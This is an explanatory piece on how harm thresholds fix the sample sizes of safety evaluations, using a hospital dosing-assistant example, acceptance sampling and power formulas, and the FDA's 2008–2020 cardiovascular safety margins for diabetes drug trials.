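# Setting acceptable harm thresholds and sample sizes for AI safety evaluations

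## How a harm threshold fixes the number of tests

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system causes a particular harm. Evaluators give the system a set of prompts or tasks, score each outcome as harmful or harmless, and count the harmful ones. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. To judge from the count whether the system is acceptable, someone must first decide how much harm is too much. Evaluators can then use that threshold in a short calculation to find how many cases they have to run.

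Manufacturers use the same arithmetic to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts, and doctors use it to judge a run of operations without complications. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, and its pharmacists say that more than 1 seriously wrong answer in 1,000 is unacceptable.

### The terms

A *test case* is one prompt, conversation, task or participant with a scored outcome. For the hospital, it is one dosage question together with the system's answer. The *harm rate* is the share of cases of a stated kind in which the system produces a stated harm. Questions about children's doses, where the answer depends on body weight, may well give a different rate from questions about routine adult prescriptions. Kaur makes the more general point that the observed rate depends on the test procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model.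 Where the mix of questions in the test differs from the mix expected in use, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting the results by how often each class of case is expected to occur.

*Severity* is how bad a single harmful outcome is. The pharmacists define severity when they write down what "seriously wrong" means, such as an answer that could put a patient in intensive care if a nurse followed it. The *harm threshold* is the harm rate, or the increase in harm, that would change the decision about a system. Different severities call for different thresholds. The pharmacists might accept 1 answer in 50 that is imprecise but harmless in practice.

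A test gives a *false pass* when a system above the harm threshold passes, and a *false alarm* when a system below the threshold fails. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size, or passes a system that is safe by a stated margin. *Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that a test or grader catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A grader that misses harms makes a system look safer than it is, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this error by moving the pass mark.

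The hospital may want to know whether the new system's harm rate is below the pharmacists' limit, or whether the new system is safer than the one it already has. The two questions require different calculations, and their sample sizes differ, often by a factor of ten.

### Is the harm rate below the limit?

Let p be the system's true harm rate, so the probability that one answer is free of serious error is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the probability that n answers are all free of serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system exactly at the pharmacists' limit has a p of 0.001, so it would answer 100 questions without a serious error 90% of the time, and 1,000 questions 37% of the time. A *clean result*, meaning a test with no harmful outcome, is therefore weak evidence at 100 cases and still fairly weak at 1,000.

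The evaluators need enough cases that a system at the limit would rarely come through clean. By convention "rarely" means 5% of the time, which is what people mean by 95% confidence. So they set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.001, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the hospital needs 2,995 cases. Kaur gives the same number for AI red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs, and 299 cases for a limit of 1 in 100. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also gives 2,995 for software that reads amounts and account numbers off financial documents. The formula doesn't depend on the type of harm, so any harm with a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs the same sample.

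The formula can be approximated without a calculator. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the required sample is about 3/p. Likewise, if n cases produce no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, and it has been a standard warning to surgeons since. The approximation is close even for small samples. For 20 patients, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. Surgeons had been recommending the technique based on single series like these. No series had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged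 from 4 in 1,000 operations in one series to 12 in 100 in another.

The required sample size is about 3/p, so halving the threshold doubles the number of cases. If the pharmacists tighten their limit to 1 in 2,000, the hospital needs 5,990 cases; at 1 in 10,000 it needs 29,956. The test has to be long enough that a system at the limit would make about three serious errors on average, so that seeing none would be surprising. If errors are half as common, it takes twice as many cases to expect three.

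These are minimum figures. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection, describes the number from the formula as necessary but not sufficient, because a single failure raises the number of tests required. The cases must also be independent. Ten rewordings of one question provide less information than ten separate questions. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the related cases used.

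The number of cases needed grows again when there are several harms to rule out. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that separate 95% bounds on many kinds of error do not give a joint 95% guarantee. Suppose the pharmacists list ten kinds of serious error, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the system is right at the limit on all of them. If the hospital ran ten independent tests of 2,995 cases each, there would be a 40% chance that at least one test showed no errors by luck. To bring that down to 5%, the hospital would have to cut the chance for each test to 0.5%, which takes 5,296 cases for each kind of error.

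### Passing a system that deserves to pass

So far the calculation limits the risk to patients, but not the supplier's risk of having a good system rejected. A system with a true rate of 1 serious error in 5,000 has one-fifth of the error rate the pharmacists allow. Its chance of answering 2,995 questions without a serious error is 0.9998²⁹⁹⁵, or about 55%, so the hospital would reject it almost half the time.

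The remedy is to run more cases and allow a few failures. Factory inspectors have long worked this way. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a plan by a pair of numbers: n, the number of items inspected, and c, the largest number of defects that still lets the batch through. The probability that a system with harm rate p passes is the probability of seeing c failures or fewer:

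P(pass) = the sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. When c is zero, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the clean-result formula. For each value of c, the evaluators can find the smallest n at which a system at the limit passes at most 5% of the time. The results for the hospital are as follows.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system at 1 in 5,000 passes | Chance that a system at 1 in 2,000 passes |
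|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 87% | 39% |
| 4 | about 9,150 | 96% | 52% |

Every row gives patients the same protection, but testing more cases lowers the risk of a false alarm. Testing about 6,300 cases and allowing up to two serious errors, instead of testing 2,995 and allowing none, raises the good system's chance of passing from 55% to 87%. At these sample sizes, a hospital that insists on zero errors because it sounds stricter does less testing but makes its patients no safer.

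The last column covers an acceptable system closer to the limit. An error rate of 1 in 2,000 is half the limit, yet a system with that rate fails the test about half the time even with 9,150 cases. To pass it 80% of the time, the hospital would need roughly 19,400 cases and would allow 12 errors. *CORE-RL* (2026) finds the same pattern in software that learns to control simulated robots. There, 45 trial runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but the number of runs required climbs quickly as the system's actual rate nears the limit. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a factory example. An inspector who wants to accept batches with 5% defects and reject batches with 15% needs to sample 51 items from a batch of 500. If the inspector must reject batches with 8% defects at the same error rates, the sample rises to 226, nearly half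 the batch.

Inspectors call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the customer's risk, naming each after the party that bears it. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10%, respectively, as the usual values and says the customer should choose the defect rate that counts as unacceptable. The hospital therefore sets the threshold, and the supplier mainly helps decide how many extra cases are worth paying for to avoid failing by chance.

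Evaluators can use fewer test cases by testing in stages. In one plan from the same chapter, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective, rejects it if four or more are, and checks another 88 if two or three are. *CORE-RL* recommends something similar for AI systems, with more sampling only where a pass still looks possible. The stages have to be part of the plan from the start. If a team fails the 2,995-case test and retests the unchanged system on 2,995 new questions, the false-pass rate for a system at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

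### Is one system safer than another?

Now suppose the hospital already uses a dosage system that makes serious errors on 2% of a set of especially hard questions. The supplier offers a new version and says it has cut the rate to 1%. The hospital wants to know whether the difference is real, which doesn't depend on any harm limit. Each system's observed rate is uncertain, so the uncertainty in the difference combines both.

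The standard formula for the number of cases each system needs, which Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* writes out with code, is:

n = ( z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The value of z₁ sets how often the test wrongly finds a difference between equally safe systems. It is 1.96 for a 5% error rate in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The value of z₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.337 and 0.145. Squaring their sum gives 0.2318, and dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300 cases per system, or 4,600 answers to grade.

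Halving the difference to be detected increases the number of cases needed more than halving a threshold does. If the new version only lowers the rate to 1.5%, the hospital needs about 10,800 cases per system. Random error in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a difference half as large requires half the random error and therefore four times the cases. The factor here is 4.7 because an observed rate has more random error when the true rate is 1.5% than when it is 1%. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) gives the same fourfold rule for clinical trials that compare averages.

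Comparisons at low rates need many cases for the same reason. Showing that a new system has cut serious errors from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 cases per system, whereas 2,995 cases without a serious error would have shown that its rate was below the pharmacists' limit. Kaur points out this gap in published AI evaluations. A set of 299 prompts is enough to bound a harm rate at 1 in 100, but detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per system, so a test large enough to bound a rate can be far too small to detect a change in it.

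The comparison can need fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference question by question, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions and this shared difficulty then cancels out. Sabr Research describes the version for right-or-wrong answers, where only the questions on which the systems disagree provide information about the difference. In the best case for the hospital, the old system also got wrong every question the new system gets wrong. The sample needed to detect the fall from 2% to 1% then drops from about 2,300 questions to about 780. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, using the same questions doesn't reduce the sample.

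The formula should use the *smallest effect that matters*, which is the smallest difference between two systems or groups that would change a decision. Medicine, where the idea developed, calls this the minimal important difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns evaluators against using the difference they hope to report. A supplier that expects its new version to cut errors from 2% to 0.5% will calculate that it needs only a small sample. If the hospital would switch for a fall to 1.5%, a trial that small will probably miss an improvement of that size, as well as an equally large increase in errors.

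For safety questions 80% power may be too low, since one time in five the study would miss a difference of exactly the size that matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for at least 95% power in studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, because missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm. Raising the power to 95% increases the hospital's comparison from about 2,300 to about 3,800 cases per system. The paper also objects to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. To conclude that two systems are about equally safe, a team has to state beforehand how large a difference it would ignore, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

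### Sizing by convenience

An evaluator can also use any of these formulas in reverse, starting with the number of cases and solving for the threshold. The answer looks just as exact.

Suppose the hospital's evaluation team has 200 dosage questions, because a pharmacist had a week to write them. Setting (1 − p)²⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1.49%, so if the system makes no serious errors, the team can rule out only harm rates above about 1.5%, which is 15 times the pharmacists' limit. A system that makes 5 serious errors per 1,000 answers, five times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of making none on the 200 questions. The 1.5% figure depends on the number of questions and not on the severity of the error, so it would be the same for a misspelt drug name as for a fatal overdose.

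The team's calculation is correct, and it becomes a problem only if somebody writes 1.5% into the plan as the acceptable rate. That would be *sizing by convenience*, which means choosing the threshold or effect size to suit the available sample or a textbook convention instead of basing it on the harm. Comparisons between systems can have the same problem. With 200 cases per system and a starting rate of 2%, the team has 80% power only if the rate rises to about 8% or more. It could not reliably detect an improvement of any size, because even a fall from 2% to zero needs about 390 cases per system. If the team then declares a fourfold rise to be "the effect of interest", its power calculation is valid, but the study would probably miss a doubling of serious errors.

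Cook and colleagues report that medical trial teams, too, often seem to pick the target difference for convenience or to fit the research budget. Trialists call it the "sample size samba" when a team adjusts the assumptions until the calculation yields the sample it wanted. *Pitfalls in the design and analysis of paediatric clinical trials* suggests that this may have happened in a trial on ventilated children that ended inconclusively. The planners had assumed a standard deviation of 2 days for the outcome. When the investigators later recalculated the figure from the earlier trial that had supplied it, they got 3.6 days. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, the trial needed about three times as many children as planned.

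Review before the trial does not reliably catch the problem. *Finding Alternatives to the Dogma of Power Based Sample Size Calculation* cites a survey of 446 protocols submitted to UK ethics committees in 2009, only 43% of which justified the treatment effect used to calculate the sample size. In a separate set of 50 trials, *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* found that committees commented on the sample size in nine. About half of the other 41 protocols had incomplete calculations and no justification for the target effect. A missing justification does not prove that researchers chose the target effect for convenience, but a reader of the protocol cannot tell whether they did.

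AI researchers face the same choice and occasionally say so. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether people find a chatbot less persuasive after hearing that it is politically biased. The researchers sized the study to detect a 25% loss of persuasiveness, aiming for 500 people in each of four groups. They wrote of the 25% figure, "We have no scientific justification for this number," but explained that they chose it because a chatbot with a quarter less persuasive power would still be very persuasive. Most papers are less candid. The exact number matters little in a study of this kind, but it would matter if a hospital were using the result to decide whether to let a system advise on insulin.

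### Why the threshold has to come from people who know the harm

The formulas connect four quantities: the threshold or difference, the false-pass rate, the power and the number of cases. Any three determine the fourth. A statistician can use the formulas to tell the hospital what a test of 200, 2,995 or 20,000 cases will detect, but not whether 1 serious error in 1,000 is tolerable. That depends on how often a nurse or a second pharmacist catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, what happens to the patient if neither does, how often staff make the same mistake unaided, and how many questions are asked. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means a serious error about every three weeks at 50 questions a day, and ten errors a day at 10,000 questions a day across a hospital chain.

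Several fields use the same division of labour. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, the owner of the workflow chooses the maximum tolerable error rate. Cook and colleagues say the target difference in a definitive trial should be important to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients, health professionals, regulators or funders. They require an explanation of why the difference matters unless the outcome is death or another serious adverse event, and even then somebody has to choose the size of the difference. To set it, they prefer asking patients and professionals directly, or tying the outcome to changes that patients recognise as improvement. Their last resort is relying solely on a standardised effect size, such as the convention that half a standard deviation is a "medium" effect, because such a convention does not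 show what the outcome means to anyone.

The 5% false-pass rate is also a convention and needs the same scrutiny. A system that passes can have much more than a 5% chance of being unsafe. Suppose 100 suppliers submit dosage systems to the hospital's 2,995-case test, and 90 of the systems are right at the edge of unacceptable while the other 10 have a rate of 1 in 5,000. On average, 4.5 of the bad systems and 5.5 of the good ones pass, so nearly half of the systems with a clean result are ones the pharmacists would not want. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how many bad systems are submitted and how much harm a mistake does. Under Kaur's rule, a clean result suffices only if it is more probable from a safe system than from an unsafe one by at least a certain factor. That factor is the harm of releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm of needlessly delaying a safe one,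 multiplied by the odds, before any testing, that the system is unsafe. The regulator has to choose the ratio of harms. If it considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay and starts from even odds, distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one half as high takes 9,204 clean cases.

There are fair objections to leaving thresholds to experts. Experts disagree, and Cook and colleagues accept that different groups will have different views of what difference matters. The pharmacists might also name a rate that no affordable test could confirm, so the hospital couldn't show that the system meets it. Cook and colleagues allow practicality to influence the choice of outcome and target, as long as getting the smallest sample isn't the only reason for the choice. But the hospital's budget for test cases doesn't change how much an overdose harms a patient. If the team can afford only 200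 questions, it can report that the serious-error rate is probably below 1.5%, but that it hasn't shown the rate meets the 0.1% the pharmacists asked for. The hospital might then restrict the system to low-risk drugs, have a pharmacist check each answer, or wait.

Value-of-information analysis is an alternative that needs no fixed target. Cook and colleagues list it among the available methods and describe it as uncommon in practice. It compares the cost of each additional case with the value of the extra information to the decision, and testing stops when another case would cost more than it is worth. The hospital would have to put a price on a serious dosing error instead of naming a threshold, which is the same judgement in a form that pharmacists might find harder to agree on.

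## Diabetes drugs: a safety margin that set the size of trials

In December 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, limited how far a new diabetes drug could raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The hospital's pharmacists had to make the same kind of choice. Companies sized their trials to meet the FDA's limit until the agency withdrew it in 2020. A test case in these trials is one patient, and the scored outcome is whether the patient has one of those events during the trial.

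### What prompted the limits

People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin, so their blood sugar stays high and gradually damages their eyes, kidneys and arteries. Before 2008, a company could get a drug approved by showing that it lowered blood sugar. But a drug that lowers blood sugar can still harm the heart, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in these patients.

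A background paper by the FDA (2018) lists the findings that worried regulators. In 1970 researchers reported that patients taking tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In 2005 an analysis of five muraglitazar trials found that 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. Two years later Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. In 2008 the ACCORD trial reported 257 deaths among patients treated intensively to lower their blood sugar and 203 among those on standard treatment.

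Companies' pre-approval trials were too small to settle such doubts and mostly enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the whole development programme for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin.

In July 2008 the FDA consulted a panel of outside advisers, most of whom thought it reasonable to require an upper bound on the risk ratio of between 1.2 and 1.4. The risk ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, and the upper bound is the top of its 95% confidence interval. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set a two-stage rule. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound was below 1.8. If the bound was still above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The guidance doesn't explain the choice of either number.

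### From a limit to a number of heart attacks

The precision of such a trial depends on how many events it records, and only indirectly on how many patients it enrols. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is zero when the two groups have equal risk and puts a doubling and a halving of risk equally far from zero. Suppose two groups of equal size have D events in total, split about evenly. Each group adds a variance of roughly 1 divided by its own number of events, or 2/D, so the total variance is about 4/D and the standard error is about 2/√D.

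A drug passes if its estimated log ratio plus 1.96 standard errors is below ln M, where M is the limit. If the drug has no effect on the heart, its estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero 90% of the time. To give a harmless drug a 90% chance of passing, ln M must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors. Substituting 2/√D for the standard error and solving for D gives:

D = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln M)²

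Here z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 1.28. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) gives the general version, Schoenfeld's formula, which also covers groups of unequal size. The numerator is 42.03. Dividing it by 0.3455 for a limit of 1.8 gives 122 events, and dividing it by 0.0688 for a limit of 1.3 gives 611. The company testing semaglutide in the SUSTAIN-6 trial planned to continue until at least 122 events had occurred, and *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* gives about 611 as the expected count for TECOS, a trial of sitagliptin.

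The table applies the formula to the limits the FDA and its advisers considered at various times. The last column uses a rate of 2.5 events per 100 patients a year, the low end of what the TECOS planners expected without the drug.

| Limit on the upper bound | Events needed | Highest observed ratio that passes | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 | about 50,600 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | about 24,400 |
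| 1.4 | 372 | 1.14 | about 14,900 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | about 10,200 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | about 4,900 |

Within the advisers' range, a limit of 1.2 requires more than three times as many events as a limit of 1.4. Raising the limit from 1.3 to 1.8 cuts the required number of events by 80%.

A looser limit also makes a harmful drug more likely to pass. A drug that really raised the risk by 30% would pass a 122-event test against the 1.8 limit about 44% of the time, but a 611-event test against the 1.3 limit only 2.5% of the time. A drug that raised the risk by 20% would still pass the larger test about one time in six. From a baseline of 25 events per 1,000 patients a year, a 30% increase would add 7.5 heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

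The FDA anticipated part of this problem. It warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. A trial would need more than 460 events to produce that result, and its confidence interval would start at about 1.25, which is good evidence of harm. The agency therefore expected reviewers to look at the estimate as well as the upper bound.

The calculation also assumes that the drug has no effect on the risk. *Sample size determination in superiority or non-inferiority clinical trials with time-to-event data* (2018) gives a formula that replaces ln M with the difference between ln M and the logarithm of the ratio the planners expect. A company that expects its drug to cut the risk by 10% needs 311 events to meet the 1.3 limit, while one that expects a 10% increase needs 1,507.

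### What the trials found and what they cost

*Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* (Birker, Meier and Nauck, 2022) lists 16 large trials of new diabetes drugs, with about 146,000 patients in total. The trials' planners took the threshold from the regulator. For example, *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial*, the design paper for a trial of empagliflozin, cites the FDA guidance as the basis for its limit of 1.3.

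None of the trials found that a drug raised the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. For sitagliptin, the estimated ratio was 0.98, with an upper bound of 1.09. Some of the drugs protected the heart. In LEADER, the liraglutide trial, 608 patients on the drug and 694 on placebo had an event. *The long-term cardiovascular safety and efficacy of glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) receptor agonists* gives a ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.97. The FDA later approved liraglutide and empagliflozin for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing*.

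LEADER could show that benefit because it recorded 1,302 events, more than twice the 611 needed to rule out a 30% increase. With only 611 events and the same ratio, the confidence interval would have been about 0.74 to 1.02. Liraglutide would have passed the safety test, but the trial would not have established that it prevented heart attacks.

The trials also found a harm that the limit didn't cover. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were almost equally common on saxagliptin and placebo, 613 against 609. But Birker and colleagues list 289 patients admitted to hospital for heart failure on saxagliptin and 228 on placebo, in groups of about equal size. That is 27% more, with an upper bound of about 1.5, so saxagliptin would have failed if the FDA had applied its 1.3 limit to heart failure. The agency had named three outcomes that companies should count and left others optional,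 and most companies based their main test on those three.

Hirshberg and Katz (2013), in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, put the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 per patient and as much as $250 million per trial. At that cost per patient, the 16 trials would have cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. Both authors worked for AstraZeneca, which had an interest in lighter requirements, but their warning that small companies might no longer be able to develop a diabetes drug on their own doesn't depend on the exact sum.

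Other regulators made different choices with the same evidence. Hirshberg and Katz report that the European agency required an outcome trial only when a company claimed a specific benefit or there was some sign of harm. Japan's regulator required none, reasoning that Japanese patients with diabetes die more often of cancer than of heart disease.

### Why the agency dropped the limits

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk, even without any warning sign. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of ten to nine in favour. The advisers agreed that the trials had been valuable but disagreed about the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. Most wanted to replace the two stages, and many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5.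 Companies had filled the trials with heart disease patients so that events would accumulate faster, and several advisers worried that such trials revealed little about other patients or other harms.

The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020. It explained in *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) that no trial had found an increased risk of heart attack or stroke and that some had found a reduced risk. It also cited its advisers' view that follow-up trials should depend on warning signs in a drug's own data.

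Eight drugs had completed such a trial by the 2018 meeting, and none had failed. If each drug is treated as one independent case, the clean-result formula gives an upper bound of 31% on the share of new diabetes drugs that would fail. The drugs came from only three classes, so the effective sample size was smaller than eight. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the next new class of drug will be safe. It better supports easing the requirement for further drugs from the same three classes, though most of the advisers opposed applying one drug's results to another. The original safety concern had also weakened. PowerPak's *Cardiovascular Outcome Trials (CVOTs)*, a training course for pharmacists, reports that a later trial of rosiglitazone found a ratio of 0.99 for its main outcome, with an upper bound of 1.16, although critics thought that trial was underpowered.

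The replacement guidance sets minimum numbers of patients instead of a maximum risk. The FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two, and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. If a side effect never appears in 4,000 patient-years, the rule of three puts its rate below about 1 in 1,300 a year. These minimums give less reassurance about common events like heart attacks. Even with an equally large comparison group and the event rate expected in TECOS, identical results in both groups would leave an upper bound of 1.32 on the relative risk.

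Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that drug companies also objected to the new numbers, commenting that 4,000 patient-years was unnecessarily large and lacked justification. In May 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft.

### The smallest difference that matters

The FDA's limits are part of a longer effort in medicine to establish minimal important differences. *Minimal important differences in the social sciences, part 1* (Hanretty, 2024) gives the example of a weight-loss drug. A 14-kilogram loss is impressive and a 14-gram loss is not, so the minimal important difference lies somewhere in between.

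The smallest important change is easy to confuse with the smallest change that an instrument can detect. If a questionnaire has a standard error of measurement of 5 points, two scores for the same person must differ by 1.96 × √2 × 5, or about 14 points, before the change is unlikely to be noise. Hanretty accepts the detectable change as a lower limit on the important one for some purposes, such as scores for how democratic a country is, but rejects it for war deaths. Estimates for Iraq run from 26,000 to 1 million. If that spread reflected measurement error, researchers using this limit would have to treat a difference of several thousand deaths as unimportant, when the sensible response is to count the dead more accurately.

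A *non-inferiority margin* applies the same idea to harm. It is the largest worsening, relative to a comparator, that the people running a trial agree in advance to accept. The FDA's 1.3 was one such margin. When the comparator is an effective treatment, the margin also has to be smaller than that treatment's advantage over placebo, because otherwise a drug that did nothing could pass.

The 1.3 limit falls in the middle of the range that most of the advisers had endorsed, so it plausibly reflects their judgement of what was tolerable. The 1.8 limit is harder to defend that way. It let a company apply for approval after a trial one-fifth the size of the one needed to meet the 1.3 limit, so it looks as if it was chosen to make the trial conveniently small. One defence is that the 1.8 limit was only provisional. Fewer patients take a drug in its first years on sale, and the company still had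 to meet the 1.3 limit later. That defence depends on the company finishing the second trial promptly.

### Seven ways to choose a target

Trials designed to show a benefit need a target difference, and the DELTA2 guidance by Cook and colleagues describes seven methods for choosing one. The table applies them to an imaginary painkiller trial in which patients rate their pain from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 20 points, and the trial needs 80% power. The targets are invented, and the sample sizes are calculated from them.

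| Method | Where the target comes from | Target | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Patients who call themselves "a little better" have improved by 9 points on average | 9 | 78 |
| Opinion-seeking | Patients and doctors name the smallest gain that would justify the side effects | 8 | 99 |
| Health-economic | The drug costs £600 more, and the health service will pay £50 per point | 12 | 44 |
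| Evidence review | Similar drugs achieved 6 points in earlier trials | 6 | 175 |
| Pilot study | A trial with 20 patients per group found 15 points | 15 | 28 |
| Distribution | A change must exceed the questionnaire's measurement error | 14 | 33 |
| Standardised effect size | Half a standard deviation counts as a "medium" effect | 10 | 63 |

The anchor method relies on patients' judgements of what difference matters, and the health-economic method relies on the judgement of whoever pays for treatment. Opinion-seeking also relies on such judgements if experts are asked what difference would matter, but it produces a forecast if they are asked what difference they expect. Evidence reviews and pilot studies also produce forecasts, and those from pilots are poor. With 20 patients per group, a result of 15 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 3 to 27.

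The distribution and standardised methods are based on statistical spread. If the trial enrolled a more varied group of patients, the standard deviation would rise and so would the "medium" effect, even though patients' views of what counts as worthwhile relief would be the same. Spread is needed to calculate how many patients a trial needs to detect a given target effect, but it can't determine what that target should be.

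Cook and colleagues want a target that is both important and realistic, so researchers can combine the methods. In the painkiller trial, patients care about 9 points, but similar drugs have achieved only 6. That shortfall is a reason to doubt whether the drug is worth testing, but it doesn't justify claiming that 6 points matter.

### The sample size samba

Schulz and Grimes coined the term "sample size samba" in a 2005 article in *The Lancet*. Suppose the painkiller team can recruit 66 people. It runs the formula in reverse, finds that 33 per group can detect a difference of 14 points, and writes in the protocol that 14 points is the clinically important difference. The team could even use the distribution method to justify that number. But the trial would have only a 45% chance of detecting the 9-point improvement that patients notice.

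Choosing the target to fit the sample size is more alarming in a safety trial. If a company could wait for only 40 cardiovascular events, its trial would have 90% power only against a limit of 2.8. To call the trial adequate, the company would have to accept that the drug might nearly triple the risk of those events.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a team has done this, but they can examine the reason given for the target. *Percutaneous Left Ventricular Unloading During High-Risk Coronary Intervention* describes a trial of pumps that support the heart while doctors open blocked arteries. With 250 patients, the trial can detect a 38% reduction in the rate of deaths and complications, but would probably miss a 20% reduction. The planners explain that 38% is the smallest benefit that would justify routine use of a device with considerable costs and risks. That argument does not depend on the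 number of patients, and anyone who thinks a smaller benefit would justify using the device can dispute it.

Schulz and Grimes argued that even a small trial is useful if it is unbiased and its investigators report it honestly, because others can pool its results with those of similar trials. They objected to presenting a sample size set by availability as though it came from a judgement about patients.

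### Objections to asking the experts

Experts who choose targets are often too optimistic about the treatments they work on. A team that plans for a 25% reduction in heart attacks needs about 380 events for 80% power. If the true reduction is 15%, the trial's power falls to 35%, and the team would have needed about 1,190 events to keep it at 80%. As with the hospital's supplier, the remedy is to plan for the smallest effect that matters.

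In a safety trial, an overly optimistic forecast of the drug's effect mostly hurts the sponsor. A company that expects its drug to reduce heart attacks by 10% will plan for 311 events, and if the drug is actually neutral, it will fail the 1.3 test more than a third of the time. Whatever the forecast, a drug at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing. Patients lose protection if the margin is loosened, so the margin needs closer scrutiny than the sponsor's forecast.

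Disagreement among experts and patients is harder to resolve. Hanretty cites a paper that found most funders treat a 5% loss of body weight as the minimal important difference, but the paper itself argued for about 20%. Even semaglutide, at about 15%, falls short of the stricter standard. The FDA's advisers also disagreed about the heart-risk limits. It is better to calculate the sample size for each proposed limit, as in the table of FDA limits, and have a named body choose among the limits in public than to average the answers, which would hide the disagreement. Structured methods for questioning experts, which a later section covers, can at least show whether people disagree about the facts or about how much harm to accept.

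Trial teams can also set loose margins, and the choice of scale can make a loose margin look strict. The *OPTIA-AF trial* compares drug regimens for preventing clots in patients with coronary stents who have been treated for an irregular heartbeat. Its planners expect 5% of patients on the continued regimen to have a serious event within two years, and set the margin at 4 percentage points. A rate of 9% would be 1.8 times as high, the same ratio as the FDA's provisional limit. The planners cite similar margins in earlier trials, and say they tested other assumptions and want to avoid an uninformative result in a field where events are rare. But a margin of 1.5 points, or a ratio of 1.3, would require about 3,300 patients per group instead of the planned 500.

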